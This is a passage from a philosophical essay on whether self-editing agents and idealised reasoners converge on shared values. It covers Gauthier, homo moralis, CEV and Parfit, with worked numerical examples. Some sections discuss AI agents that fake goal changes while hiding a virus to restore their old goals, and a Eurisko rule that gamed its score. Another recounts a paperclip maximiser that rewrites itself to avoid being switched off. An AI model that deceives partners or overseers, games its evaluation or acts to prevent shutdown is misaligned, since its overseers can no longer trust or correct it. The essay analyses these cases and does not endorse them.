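A straightforward maximiser gets *u*′ from his own kind, and from constrained maximisers he gets 1 with probability *q* and *u*′ otherwise. His average is

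*r*[*q* + (1 − *q*)*u*′] + (1 − *r*)*u*′ = *u*′ + *rq*(1 − *u*′).

Her average is higher when *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) exceeds *rq*(1 − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*qu*′. Dividing both sides by *rq*(*u*″ − *u*′) gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′/[*r*(*u*″ − *u*′)].

The first term on the right is the ratio of the gain from exploiting someone to the gain from cooperating. The second reflects a constrained maximiser's losses to people who exploit her. With *u*″ = 2/3, *u*′ = 1/3 and *r* = 1/2, the terms are 2 and 1, so constraint is the better policy only if constrained maximisers recognise each other more than three times as often as they are fooled. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, the ratio is 4, and a constrained maximiser averages about 0.43 against 0.40 for a straightforward maximiser.

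With these payoffs the threshold works out at 1 + 1/*r*, so it depends heavily on the company an agent keeps:

| Share of constrained maximisers | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| One in ten | 11 |
| One in four | 5 |
| One in two | 3 |
| Nearly everyone | about 2 |

At a ratio of 4, constrained agents do better than straightforward ones only where they already make up more than a third of the population. If agents switch to whichever disposition is doing better, a population that starts above that share will become constrained, and one that starts below it will become straightforward. This is the earlier toy rule with two attractors, applied to a population instead of a single agent. Whether Ruth would benefit from becoming trustworthy might therefore depend on which town she lives in.

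MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* summarises Gauthier's argument in two steps. It is rational to acquire the constrained disposition because it gives the best results practically available in dealings with people who share it. Once an agent has the disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Critics have doubted the second step and objected that Gauthier never explains how anyone acquires a disposition. Ruth's editing kit solves the problem of acquiring one, because she can use it to make herself hate breaking promises, and in the morning she will want to repay Dev.

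But in that case she has changed what she wants, whereas Gauthier's agent needs to change only how she chooses. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, argues that this is coherent. He treats a player's payoffs as her preferences in decisions that involve nobody else, which leaves open how she should choose in a game. Two constrained maximisers could therefore share a decision rule even if one wanted money and the other revenge, and neither would have to care about the person she cooperates with.

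Conversely, agents with the same final goal can fail to coordinate. In Sugden's example, a footballer has to decide where to pass at the same moment as a teammate decides where to run. The chance of a goal is 10 per cent if both choose left, 11 per cent if both choose right, and zero otherwise. Right is the best choice for each player only if the other also chooses it, so neither has a decisive reason to choose it when they reason separately. They do have one if each asks what they should do as a team, which Sugden calls team reasoning. He thinks constrained maximisation is best understood as a form of it.

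A more serious difficulty for self-modifying agents is that the derivation above takes *r* as given. If everyone in town has an editing kit, Ruth has to guess how many people will choose constraint tonight, while they try to guess what she will choose. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improved Gauthier's model and still found that the argument works only for one rational agent entering a population of simple rule-followers. Franssen concludes that mutual constraint among agents who must all guess about one another needs very demanding assumptions.

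According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier himself had given up several key parts of the theory by 1993. He came to think he should have started from an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the other does, so the main obstacle is a lack of trust. She also objects that his "fully rational" agents seek mutual advantage before they bargain. If so, his argument for impartiality already assumes it.

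### Homo moralis

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull found a route to cooperative motives that works even when nobody can see anyone else's. In *Homo Moralis* (2013) they ask which preferences would survive if the people whose preferences earned them more became more common. The preferences that stand out belong to a type they call *homo moralis*, whose utility is

(1 − *k*)π(*x*, *y*) + *k*π(*x*, *x*).

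Here π(*x*, *y*) is the material payoff a person gets from doing *x* when the other person does *y*, and π(*x*, *x*) is what she would get if the other person also did *x*. The number *k*, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to the question "What if everyone did this?" At *k* = 0 she is purely self-interested.

One example is a prisoner's dilemma that pays 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Against a cooperator, cooperating has utility 3(1 − *k*) + 3*k* = 3 and defecting has utility 5(1 − *k*) + *k* = 5 − 4*k*, so cooperating is better when *k* is above 1/2. Against a defector, cooperating has utility 3*k* and defecting has utility (1 − *k*) + *k* = 1, so cooperating is better when *k* is above 1/3.

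Oddly, this means that someone whose *k* is 0.4 cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators, because defecting gains her 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. If her *k* is above 1/2, she cooperates with everybody, including people who take advantage of her, so *homo moralis* does not play tit for tat.

The value of *k* that selection favours depends on how often people meet others of their own type. Suppose a few newcomers do *x* in a population that does *y*, and each newcomer meets another with probability σ, however rare they are. Newcomers then earn (1 − σ)π(*x*, *y*) + σπ(*x*, *x*) on average, which is the utility of *homo moralis* with *k* equal to σ. If the existing population already maximises that quantity, newcomers cannot do better. If σ is 0.6, a rare defector among cooperators earns 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, less than the cooperators' 3, so defection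 dies out. If σ is 0.4, the defector earns 3.4 and defection spreads. When people meet at random, σ is zero and selection favours self-interest.

This result concerns populations over many generations, and it gives Ruth no reason to edit herself. Because motives are hidden, nobody will treat her better for raising her *k*, and raising it won't change whom she meets. By her present selfish standard, she would only lose money. This would change if a group of cooperators could detect her new *k* and let her in, but then her motives would be visible, as in Gauthier's model.

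### Threats and disguises

When others can see an agent's motives, the agent can also benefit from unpleasant changes to them. Miller and colleagues quote Omohundro's suggestion that an agent might give itself a taste for costly revenge and show this to an opponent, who would then be afraid to attack. In one of their examples, two agents must agree how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that edits itself to find anything less than $80 unbearable will probably get $80, but if both agents make that edit, both get nothing.

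Honesty can also be a disadvantage. In one model, an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will leave, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who is unsure will only raid the fields. An agent that can't lie will announce that the castle is strong when it is, so its silence at other times reveals that the castle is weak. If the agent loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 2 when the fields are raided, the honest agent loses 5 on average. An agent that everyone knows to be a liar loses 2, because the attacker stays unsure.

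In the strangest case, a paperclip maximiser expects to meet enemies, so it makes itself horrified by green paperclips and tells everyone. Its enemies then make green paperclips to torment it, which gives its earlier self what it wanted, more paperclips.

An agent would often serve its old goals best by only pretending to change. Other agents know this and will look for evidence of change that is hard to fake. The agent could respond by really changing but hiding a virus that later restores its old goals. The changed agent doesn't want to be restored, so it has to spend resources searching for a virus it may not remember planting. The possibility of a virus also gives its partners a reason to trust it less.

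*Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (Waser, 2014) quotes the computer scientist Douglas Lenat's account of Eurisko, a program that wrote rules for making discoveries and scored them by their worth. One rule soon had almost the highest possible score. Lenat found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture. The score rewarded apparent usefulness, so a rule that only appeared useful could score near the top, although no other agent was judging motives in this case.

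Even honest edits can leave an agent with a goal it would originally have rejected. In another example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that is half paperclips and half thumbtacks because it expects this to produce more of what it first wanted. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt the same preferences. By their mixed goals, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The original paperclip maximiser has chosen each step freely and now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have protected itself by refusing any later change that its original goal would count as a loss, but an ally might not trust an agent that still judges changes by its old goal.

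The alliance gives two agents the same final goals, but those goals are a mixture of the ones they started with. If a paperclip maximiser had allied with an agent that valued staples, it would have ended up half devoted to staples.

### Competition and evolutionary attractors

Miller and colleagues also describe conditions under which agents might converge whatever their initial motives. Many agents with the same technology compete for resources they need to survive, any agent slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies, and the agents fail to coordinate to reduce the competition. Each day they meet in pairs and play something like a prisoner's dilemma, and the more weight an agent's utility function gives to influencing others, the more resources it wins. An agent that keeps 10 per cent of its weight on paperclips loses to one that keeps 5 per cent, which loses to one that keeps 2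 per cent. The survivors give nearly all their weight to influence and survival.

One of the three, an economist, gives his students a grim version of this. Lord Voldemort destroys a starving city's food and offers to free 70 per cent of the people from the need to eat, choosing those who mutilate themselves most. Mild injuries wouldn't be enough to win, because some of the losers would hurt themselves slightly more to take the winners' places. So nearly everyone ends up dead or close to death. In the same way, competing agents would give up everything they care about except winning.

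If a single utility function is best at winning resources, every survivor will have something close to it. Miller and colleagues stress that this is "merely a possibility", and they give good reasons for doubt. The best function near a black hole may differ from the best one in empty space. Convergence may also weaken the competition that causes it, because agents that come to share some goals can cooperate more easily.

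There may also be no single best utility function even in one place. In one example, agents are either Aggressive or Passive. When an Aggressive agent meets a Passive one, the Aggressive agent gets 4 and the Passive one gets 1. Two Passive agents get 2 each, and two Aggressive agents fight and get nothing. If a share *a* of the population is Aggressive, an Aggressive agent averages 4(1 − *a*) and a Passive one averages *a* + 2(1 − *a*) = 2 − *a*. These are equal when *a* is 2/3. With more Aggressive agents than that, Passive agents do better, and with fewer, Aggressive agents do. The population therefore settles at two-thirds Aggressive and one-third Passive, and the two groups continue to want different things.

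Waser, an AI researcher, is more confident that minds will be alike. Yudkowsky has argued that the space of possible minds is so large that nobody can reliably predict what a non-human intelligence would want. Waser doubts that the space of *stable* minds is nearly as large, because of what he calls "evolutionary attractors". He cites an earlier work by the futurist John Smart for this claim rather than deriving it, so it is closer to a conjecture than a result. Even if he is right, some of the few stable minds could be horrible. Waser also worries that nearby attractors might make a design unsafe.

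Waser argues that any agent with enough foresight will see that ignoring other people's interests works only until "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". He reports an objection by Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman, who ask what happens if the AI is too powerful for humans to threaten. He replies that many diverse agents will outperform a single immense one, so sociability will *eventually* win. But even if that arrangement works best overall, a dominant agent might still prefer to dominate. Waser accepts that an AI could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem, and he proposes giving it moral emotions that it can't edit. He says guilt and shame, which people can't switch off, often save them from greed and addiction. This precaution would seem unnecessary if self-editing agents could be relied on to become sociable by themselves.

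### Whether competition would last

All this assumes that competition keeps shaping what agents want. An agent with settled values can do whatever a ruthless competitor would do, build up the same resources, and use them later to make paperclips or help its sister. If this works, competition selects among strategies but not among final goals.

The answer holds only if the agent can keep its values with little effort while it grows. To expand, it must copy itself, build successors or redesign its own mind, and each time it has to check that the result still shares its values. An agent that would accept almost any powerful successor can skip these checks. Suppose two lineages start at the same size, and one grows 9 per cent a generation because it checks, while the other grows 10 per cent. The lineage that skips the checks is about two and a half times as large as the other after a hundred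 generations, and more than nine thousand times as large after a thousand.

But a careless lineage's descendants may share little with their founder except carelessness. Checking might also come to take almost no effort once agents understood their own designs well enough, or one agent might gain control in the first hundred generations and stop the race. If either happens early, settled values look more likely to prevail, and the future would then contain whatever goals the leading agents happened to have when the race stopped. Otherwise, competition looks more likely to prevail, and the goals that spread would be those that help agents spread. Nothing in the argument implies that those goals would be pleasant to have. Miller and colleagues compare this to people choosing their children's genes under fierce competition, where those who care only about reproducing displace everyone else.

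### People with nothing to offer

The helpfulness rewarded in Gauthier's model depends on what the other party can do in return. In his condition, the benefit of cooperating is *u*″ − *u*′. If mutual cooperation is worth only 0.4 instead of 2/3, with the other numbers as before, the threshold for *p*/*q* rises from 3 to 15. If cooperation with someone adds nothing, no ratio is high enough. An agent gains nothing by restraining itself towards a person who can neither help nor harm it, however much that person suffers. People who are bad at reading motives also lose protection, because a convincing pretence works on them as well as a real motive. Together, these limits leave infants, most animals and anyone not yet born unprotected.

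*Homo moralis* is a little more generous, because asking "What if everyone did this?" could lead a rich person to help a poor one if she considers that she might have been poor herself. But her utility doesn't include the other person's welfare, and she has no such reason to help a creature whose place she could never have occupied.

Reputation could extend the protection. Miller and colleagues suggest that a powerful AI might treat life on Earth well because it expects to meet equals elsewhere in the universe who will judge it by its record. This helps the weak only if those equals prefer allies who are kind to the weak. An agent that wants others to believe its threats might choose to be conspicuously cruel.

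Goal preservation gives the powerless their best hope in these models. If Ruth makes herself honest to get Dev's loan, she will want to stay honest after repaying it and will resist any edit that would change her back. Concern that an agent adopts for a reward can therefore outlast the reward. It might also extend to people who never rewarded it, because partners may find simple, general kindness easier to verify than kindness with many exceptions. None of these models shows that it would, and arguments for unconditional concern have to start from something other than the rewards it brings.

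Miller and colleagues open their paper with a story in which a paperclip maximiser rewrites itself to care about its programmers, and later about the rest of humanity, so that nobody will switch it off. Humans still have the power to do so when it first decides to care about them, but it remains kind even when it could easily kill everyone. Long afterwards, most of the agents in the universe give human welfare a small weight, which they picked up from the maximiser in making alliances.

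## Accounts of what a fully informed person would want

Ruth can find fault with her own motives even if nobody will reward her for changing them. She could use a full-information theory of a person's good as a rule for revising them, keeping the desires that would survive knowing all the relevant facts and dropping the rest. Whether this rule would make people more alike depends on why they differ. If Ruth and Dev want different things mainly because they are wrong about different facts, information will make their desires more alike. Otherwise, they may disagree just as much after correcting some of their mistakes.

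These theories tie a person's good to her own motives. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, points out that a theory without this tie has trouble explaining why she should care about her good.

### Exposing desires to the facts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test called cognitive psychotherapy. A person takes one of her desires and gathers the available information that bears on it, which means roughly the science of her day, other public evidence, and logic. She repeatedly brings this information to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment, such as when she is not drunk or in a panic. Nobody tells her what she ought to value during this process. The desire is rational if it would survive the process and irrational if it would die out.

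The test works largely by undoing associations, as when a dog stops flinching at a bell that no longer comes before a shock. Suppose a dentist hurt Ruth when she was seven, and her dread spread to every dentist and then to the smell of mouthwash. If she keeps picturing, while calm, what a modern check-up is like, the dread should fade, but her wish to keep her teeth should survive.

*Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter criticizing the theory, objects that this procedure separates healthy from unhealthy desires, not rational from irrational ones, because it retrains childhood associations instead of weighing reasons. The results also depend on what each person learned and how deeply. Two people could think about the same facts equally often and lose different desires. If a bully's pleasure in cruelty survives no matter how often he thinks about the facts, it counts as rational for him under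 Brandt's test.

Vividness can also do more than convey facts. A patient who watches enough close-up film of heart surgery may stop wanting an operation that would save his life, even though he has no false beliefs about it. Velleman (1988), examining Brandt's definitions, argues that the same facts can affect a person's desires differently depending on how they are presented. A patient who hears that nine in ten people survive the operation may agree to it but might have refused had he heard that one in ten dies. Full information then doesn't settle what he would want, and neither does hearing both versions if his answer depends on which he hears last.

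### The informed self as adviser

Someone who knows everything also has different needs from someone who doesn't. The forum post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, by Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88, gives the example of a person who wants to see a film. It would be good for her to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her wouldn't want to, because she would already know.

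Peter Railton's solution, from 1986, was to treat the informed self as an adviser. Imagined this way, an improved Ruth has full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and makes no mistakes in her thinking, including mistakes about means to ends. Whatever she would want the actual Ruth to want, after considering the actual Ruth's situation, is good for the actual Ruth. In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) calls such theories "Ideal Advisor" theories.

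The definition doesn't require Ruth's adviser to agree with Dev's, since each starts from one person's motives and adds knowledge. The philosopher Michael Smith thinks fully rational agents would all want the same things, but a follower of Railton needn't agree. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, considers theories on which the preferences of a whole community of idealised advisers make moral claims true. He asks whether the advisers could still rank the same options differently, and how to combine their rankings if they did.

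### Too many lives for one judge

To advise Ruth on how to live, the adviser has to compare the lives open to her. Rosati considers someone choosing between a secular and a religious life, each of which would make her a different person. The believer and the unbeliever care about different things, so it is hard to say whose concerns she would have if she could survey both lives at once.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable because a person can judge some lives only by living them, and living one can leave her unable to experience another without bias. If the adviser lived the lives one after another, she would keep her memories, and a woman who has been a banker and a sailor can't find out what it is like never to have left the village. The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all her memories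 at the end. Sobel replies that suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it, and that the process might drive her mad. She might also see Ruth's limited life the way a person might see her own life after severe brain damage, and conclude that Ruth would be better off dead.

Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's claim that the limits these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Murphy would drop the idealising and define a person's good by what she actually wants.

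Other critics of Sobel deny that the adviser has to be perfect. The forum post *Against utilitarianism* collects several of their replies. Stephen Campbell proposes that the adviser compare lives two at a time and accept rough results, as people do when they choose between flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa holds that she can judge a life without adopting its viewpoint. A commenter suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and some another, the two lives may be incomparable. A theory of welfare can allow for that, but it weakens the case for convergence, because two people could choose opposite lives and each have an adviser who approved.

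### The monastery and the nursery

Suppose Ruth is torn between entering a monastery and having children, and her adviser tries ten years of each. Let *w* be the weight she gives to solitude over family life, from 0 to 1, so that she favours the monastery when *w* is above 0.5. She starts at 0.5. Suppose ten years in the monastery move *w* halfway to 1, because she comes to love the quiet, and ten years of parenthood halve it.

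| Order | After the first ten years | After the second | Final preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monastery, then parenthood | 0.75 | 0.375 | Parenthood |
| Parenthood, then monastery | 0.25 | 0.625 | Monastery |

She has had the same experiences in both cases, but their order has determined what she wants. If earlier experiences had a larger effect than later ones, the result would reverse. For example, if the first decade moves *w* halfway, as before, but the second moves it only a quarter of the way, the adviser who starts in the monastery ends at about 0.56 and prefers the monastery, while the one who starts with children ends at about 0.44 and prefers children.

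Trying each life again doesn't help. Under the original rule, an adviser who alternates forever settles into a cycle, with *w* close to 2/3 after each stay in the monastery and close to 1/3 after each spell of parenthood, so her verdict depends on when she stops. Her starting point eventually makes almost no difference. Two people who start at 0.1 and 0.9 and follow the same schedule end up with almost the same *w*, while twins who follow opposite schedules continue to differ. Agreement among people who had the same education in the same order could therefore be partly a result of that order.

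Having the adviser forget one life before living the other doesn't settle the question either. She starts both lives at 0.5 and reaches 0.75 in the monastery and 0.25 with the children. When her memories return, she has two verdicts, each favouring the life in which she formed it, and they average 0.5, the value she started with.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest a kind of parliament instead, adapting an idea of Bostrom's. It would contain many versions of Ruth, extrapolated from different times in her life and along different paths, who vote and trade with one another. None of them has to live every life. But a vote may have no stable winner. Suppose three versions of Ruth rank the monastery, parenthood and a life at sea like this:

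- monastery, parenthood, sea
- parenthood, sea, monastery
- sea, monastery, parenthood

Two of the three versions of Ruth prefer the monastery to parenthood, two prefer parenthood to the sea, and two prefer the sea to the monastery. Whoever chooses which pair to vote on first can decide the result. Trading might break the deadlock if the versions care about their choices to different degrees, but then someone has to compare how strongly each one cares. crazy88 and Muehlhauser reply that they offer the parliament only as a way to learn roughly what Ruth values, and that a definition of her good would have to meet a higher standard.

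### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, extended the idea from one person to humanity to propose what people should have a very powerful AI do. He begins with an example in which Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is for box B, even though his decision is for A, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together, to the extent that those wishes agree.

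The condition that people be more like who they wished they were takes their second-order desires into account. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve. He says he's doing it because Steve hurts people, but he actually hates Steve, and he sincerely wants to be someone who hates nobody. If the AI extrapolates Fred with less hatred and finds that he would be horrified by the murder, Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. The condition that people had grown up together means that the AI should also include other people's influence on Fred, which might make him nicer.

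Yudkowsky doesn't assume that everyone's extrapolated wishes would agree. He describes an extrapolation by its spread (how unpredictable it is), its muddle (how much it contradicts itself) and its distance (how hard the result would be to explain to the person as she is now). Agreement counts for more when people's wishes are strong, clear and predictable, so a firm preference of 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one of 60 per cent. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if people's distant future selves will probably prize cheesecake for reasons nobody can now follow, that is probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes they have, but it may be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

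The proposal therefore uses convergence where it exists, but gives little evidence of how much there would be. People who wish to be better might converge if they all wanted to be kinder, but their ideals may differ more than their daily habits do. A contributor to the forum discussion *CEV* argues that agreement gets harder the further the extrapolation goes, and would first find what people agree on and then extrapolate from that. For example, Ruth and Dev may both want a quiet street today. Extrapolating that shared wish gives them a quieter street, while extrapolating each person's wishes separately might lead Ruth to want solitude and Dev to want to put on concerts.

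### Choosing an idealisation

All these accounts need someone to decide what counts as an improvement. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has long been drawn to the view that a person should value what an idealised version of her would value. In *On the limits of idealized values*, he asks what could make one idealisation the authoritative one.

Choosing a procedure for idealising a person partly means choosing her values. Suppose one procedure has Ruth spend years vividly imagining the pain of strangers, and she ends up wanting to give away half her income. Another has her spend the same years in calm detachment, and she ends up wanting to tend her garden. She knows the same facts in both cases, so whoever chooses between the procedures favours compassion or calm. If the present Ruth chooses, she does so with the motives that the procedure was supposed to correct. If an idealised Ruth chooses,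 someone must first decide which idealised Ruth, and each may recommend the procedure that produced her.

*Against utilitarianism* quotes a related objection from the philosopher David Enoch. People check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads. If the reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, improving Ruth's judgment makes obvious sense if there is an independent truth about value for her to detect, but less sense if her judgments create the value.

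Defenders can answer that many corrections don't depend on which procedure is used. Any sensible idealisation will stop Ruth drinking bleach that she mistakes for water. That is true, but it only corrects her means, since she wanted water all along. Defenders can also treat what the idealised self wants as good evidence, as Muehlhauser and crazy88 do, instead of using it to define what is good. Enoch's objection then loses its force, but they must explain what it is evidence of. Or they can hope that all reasonable procedures would give much the same result, so that the choice between them would do no harm. Carlsmith thinks the view needs strong empirical assumptions of roughly this kind, and nobody has run the procedures to check.

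Without such assumptions, Carlsmith concludes that Ruth's hypothetical selves can't determine what she should value unless she chooses to let them. She has to decide what kind of person to be, often now rather than after idealisation. She can still use idealisation to catch mistakes, but people who choose different idealisation procedures have no particular reason to end up with similar values.

### How near the start must be

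An imperfect starting point might be good enough if reflection corrects its errors. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar argument about machines he calls corrigible, which prefer to build other machines that share their human overseer's preferences. Such a machine may have only an approximate model of her preferences, but that model includes her preference for a better approximation. A range of slightly wrong starting points should therefore lead to the same result.

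Wei Dai applied this argument to the overseer in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* The overseer's values may be distorted too. She may give too much weight to the ideology of her time, prefer advisers who flatter her existing beliefs, or agree to a new kind of experience without seeing that it is dangerous. If so, a machine that serves her faithfully will lead to the right values only if she would correct these errors herself, which requires a broad basin of attraction around her true values. Dai asked whether such a basin exists and how anyone could find out.

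One commenter guessed that the basin is very thick along some dimensions and very thin along others. Good habits of reasoning can correct many particular mistakes, but bad habits may keep them from being corrected. To see how much this could matter in a toy model, let *d* be the distortion in a person's values and *o* her openness to criticism, both between 0 and 1. At each revision she removes a fraction *o* of the distortion. Her openness then follows the earlier rule with two attractors, moving halfway to 1 if it is above 0.5 and halving if it is below.

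If someone has badly distorted values but fair openness, with *d* = 0.9 and *o* = 0.6, *d* falls to 0.36, then 0.072, then about 0.007, and continues towards zero. If someone has nearly correct values but slightly less openness, with *d* = 0.1 and *o* = 0.4, *d* falls to 0.06, then 0.048, then about 0.043, and never gets below 0.039. The second person is outside the basin, even though she started much nearer the right values. Dai replied to the commenter that humanity is putting almost no effort into studying how people should revise their values, and may not be careful enough to stay inside the thin parts.

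Other commenters questioned whether there is only one possible outcome. Future people and their machines will shape each other, so a long series of steps, each acceptable to the people alive at the time, might lead to any of several stable societies. People today might find some of these societies appalling, and it would be hard to tell whether that was because the future people understood more or because something had damaged them. Another commenter recalled Soares saying that he thinks moral deliberation would converge, but hadn't been able to ask him why. According to a further reply, "true values" can only mean whatever careful reflection robustly converges on. On that view, if reflection does not robustly converge, a person's true values are not fully defined, and it may be unclear whether her present ones are distorted.

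Reflection may reach a stable end point that is still bad. In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, Armstrong describes someone who revises her morality until it is consistent and she no longer wants to change it. Her original values were the starting point, but she judges whether to stop only by the morality she has by then.

Errors make this worse, because they tend to end the process early. Armstrong imagines a person trying to balance preserving human cultures against individual freedom. If she drops either value, the conflict disappears, and her remaining values are unlikely to make her restore it. Suppose an agent starts with ten values and has a 1 per cent chance of losing each remaining one by mistake in every round of reflection. After 100 rounds it has on average 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 values left, and after 500 it has probably lost them all. Two such agents would eventually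 agree completely because neither would have any values left.

As remedies, Armstrong suggests reducing errors, settling most of the right values in advance, staying close to the starting point, or learning to recognise bad end points. A commenter proposed forbidding any revision that makes a morality simpler. But another commenter pointed out that replacing separate rules for different races with one rule for everybody also makes a morality simpler, and few would want to forbid that.

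### Trading hard desires for easy ones

An adviser who can recommend any change of desire might recommend desires that are easy to satisfy. Suppose Ruth badly wants to finish a novel but probably won't. She lives by the sea, and an edit would replace this desire with an equally strong desire to watch the tide come in. If each desire has a strength of 10 and we multiply that by her chance of satisfying it, the novel, at 20 per cent, scores 2 and the tide scores almost 10. The edit looks good by the desires she would have afterwards, but bad by her current ones, because she would give up the novel for something she doesn't want. As with her grudge, the fact that she would be glad afterwards can't settle whether the edit is good for her.

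The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines a harsher case, a pill that would replace his devotion to his spouse, friends, philosophy and mountain biking with desires for such things as mindless work and television, and leave him more satisfied over his lifetime. John Rawls complained that a theory that recommends such trades turns people into "bare persons", ready to give up any attachment for greater overall satisfaction. Theories of welfare disagree about Ruth's edit because they count different things:

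| What makes Ruth's life go well | Verdict on the edit |
|---|---|
| As much satisfied desire as possible, whatever it is for | Accept |
| Satisfying the desires she has without the edit | Refuse |
| Feeling good | Accept if watching the tide makes her happier |
| Having things that are worth having, wanted or not | Depends on what a finished novel is worth |

The first two theories differ over whether creating a desire and then satisfying it makes someone better off. If giving Ruth a thirst and then a glass of water is a gain, enough new satisfactions can outweigh the loss of the novel, but they can't if the water only brings her back to where she was. On an intermediate view, new desires can outweigh old ones only when the gain is large.

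Railton's theory doesn't settle the question, because the answer depends on what the adviser herself wants. She will tell Ruth to keep trying if she still cares about the novel, and recommend the tide if she cares more about Ruth's contentment. Yudkowsky, commenting on Muehlhauser and crazy88's post, warns against counting a foreseen desire as a reason in its own right. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin a wonderful idea, but knowing that gives him no reason to start.

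Some changes to one's own desires are easier to defend. An unwilling addict who deletes his craving, or a widower who stops longing for his dead wife to come home, may be doing what he already wants. The widower may also refuse the change because he thinks the longing is part of loving her. In these cases, the defence depends on the person's present second-order desires, which need not favour the easier life.

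An adviser whose only aim was to satisfy as much desire as possible would push Ruth, Dev and everyone else towards the desires that are easiest to satisfy. They would converge for a similar reason to the hedonistic agents with editable utility functions. An adviser who respected the desires they already had would leave their desires more different, and Ruth would still be working on her novel.

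## Whether reflection favours avoiding pain and seeking happiness

Suppose Ruth needs an operation next month, and it will be agony unless she books an anaesthetist tonight. She knows all the relevant facts, including exactly what the operation will feel like, and she isn't confused about anything, but she still doesn't care enough to book one. Derek Parfit thought that she has a reason to do so anyway, and that any theory that denies this is false.

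Parfit's argument in *On What Matters* starts from the premise that everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony. Subjectivist theories derive a person's reasons from the desires she has, or would have after careful thought. But someone could think carefully and still have no desire to avoid the agony, so these theories can't account for her reason, and Parfit concludes that they are false. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, explains why agony is a stronger example than morality. Many subjectivists already accept that someone who doesn't care about morality may have no reason to be moral, but the same claim about agony is much harder to accept.

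One objection is that a state isn't agony unless the person in it badly wants it to stop. Parfit agrees, but Ruth won't have that desire until she is on the operating table next month.

### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

The best-known example of such a person comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares equally about all his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a Tuesday, which he ignores. When Tuesday comes, he minds its pains as much as anyone would. But on any earlier day he would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. He knows that he will be the one in pain and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. Parfit allows that people can sensibly choose the worse of two pains as a penance, or to toughen themselves. This man has no such purpose and prefers the agony only because it will be on a Tuesday,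 which is no reason to prefer it, so Parfit calls his preference irrational.

An irrational preference might survive reflection. Some philosophers hope that nobody who knew the facts and thought clearly would have one. Parfit replies that they can make this true by definition, by denying that anyone who has such a preference is thinking clearly, but then they have to decide beforehand which preferences are irrational. If they mean it as a prediction, he thinks it is hard to say whether it is true.

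Suppose the man has Ruth's editing kit, and the operation would cause 10 units of pain on a Tuesday or 1 on a Wednesday. He will choose Tuesday if he keeps his indifference and Wednesday if he edits it away. On Monday he gives no weight to the pain he would feel on Tuesday but does care about the pain he would feel on Wednesday, so he keeps his indifference. He also keeps it on Tuesday, even during the operation, because changing his attitude to later Tuesdays wouldn't relieve the pain he feels that day. His indifference is a fixed point, for the same reason that a realistic agent keeps its goals.

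Parfit's other imaginary man cares half as much about anything more than a year away. He would rather have three weeks of pain in 13 months' time, which he counts as one and a half, than two weeks of pain in 11 months' time. Two months later, both ordeals are less than a year away and he wishes he had chosen the shorter one. If he foresees this, he has a reason now to stop his later self from changing the plan. He can do so by editing his preferences to fix the dividing line at a particular date, so that pain after 3 March next year, for example, counts half for the rest of his life. This makes his preferences stable, but the dividing line is at least as arbitrary as before.

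A different rule for revising desires would give a different result. The philosopher Michael Smith argues that indifference to pain on future Tuesdays makes a person's desires less coherent and unified, so a fully rational person would lose it. According to Sobel, Parfit replied that subjectivists can't use this argument. To call the distinction arbitrary, they have to say that a pain's being milder is a reason to mind it less but its being on a Tuesday isn't, and Parfit thinks only their opponents can say that. The man could also become more consistent by ceasing to care about any future pain. In the blog post *Against Subjectivism*, Hauke says this would take the same mistake further. That may be right, but consistency alone doesn't favour either change.

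Sobel thinks subjectivists can account for Ruth's reason to book the anaesthetist by adding the principle that if a person will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help bring it about. Ruth will have an excellent reason to want the agony to stop, so she has a reason to make the call. The principle requires only that she take account tonight of what she will care about next month, and leaves open what is worth caring about. Similarly, a rule against circular preferences requires her to put her options in order without settling which comes first. If Parfit insists that anyone who accepts this principle is no longer a subjectivist, Sobel is willing to give up the label.

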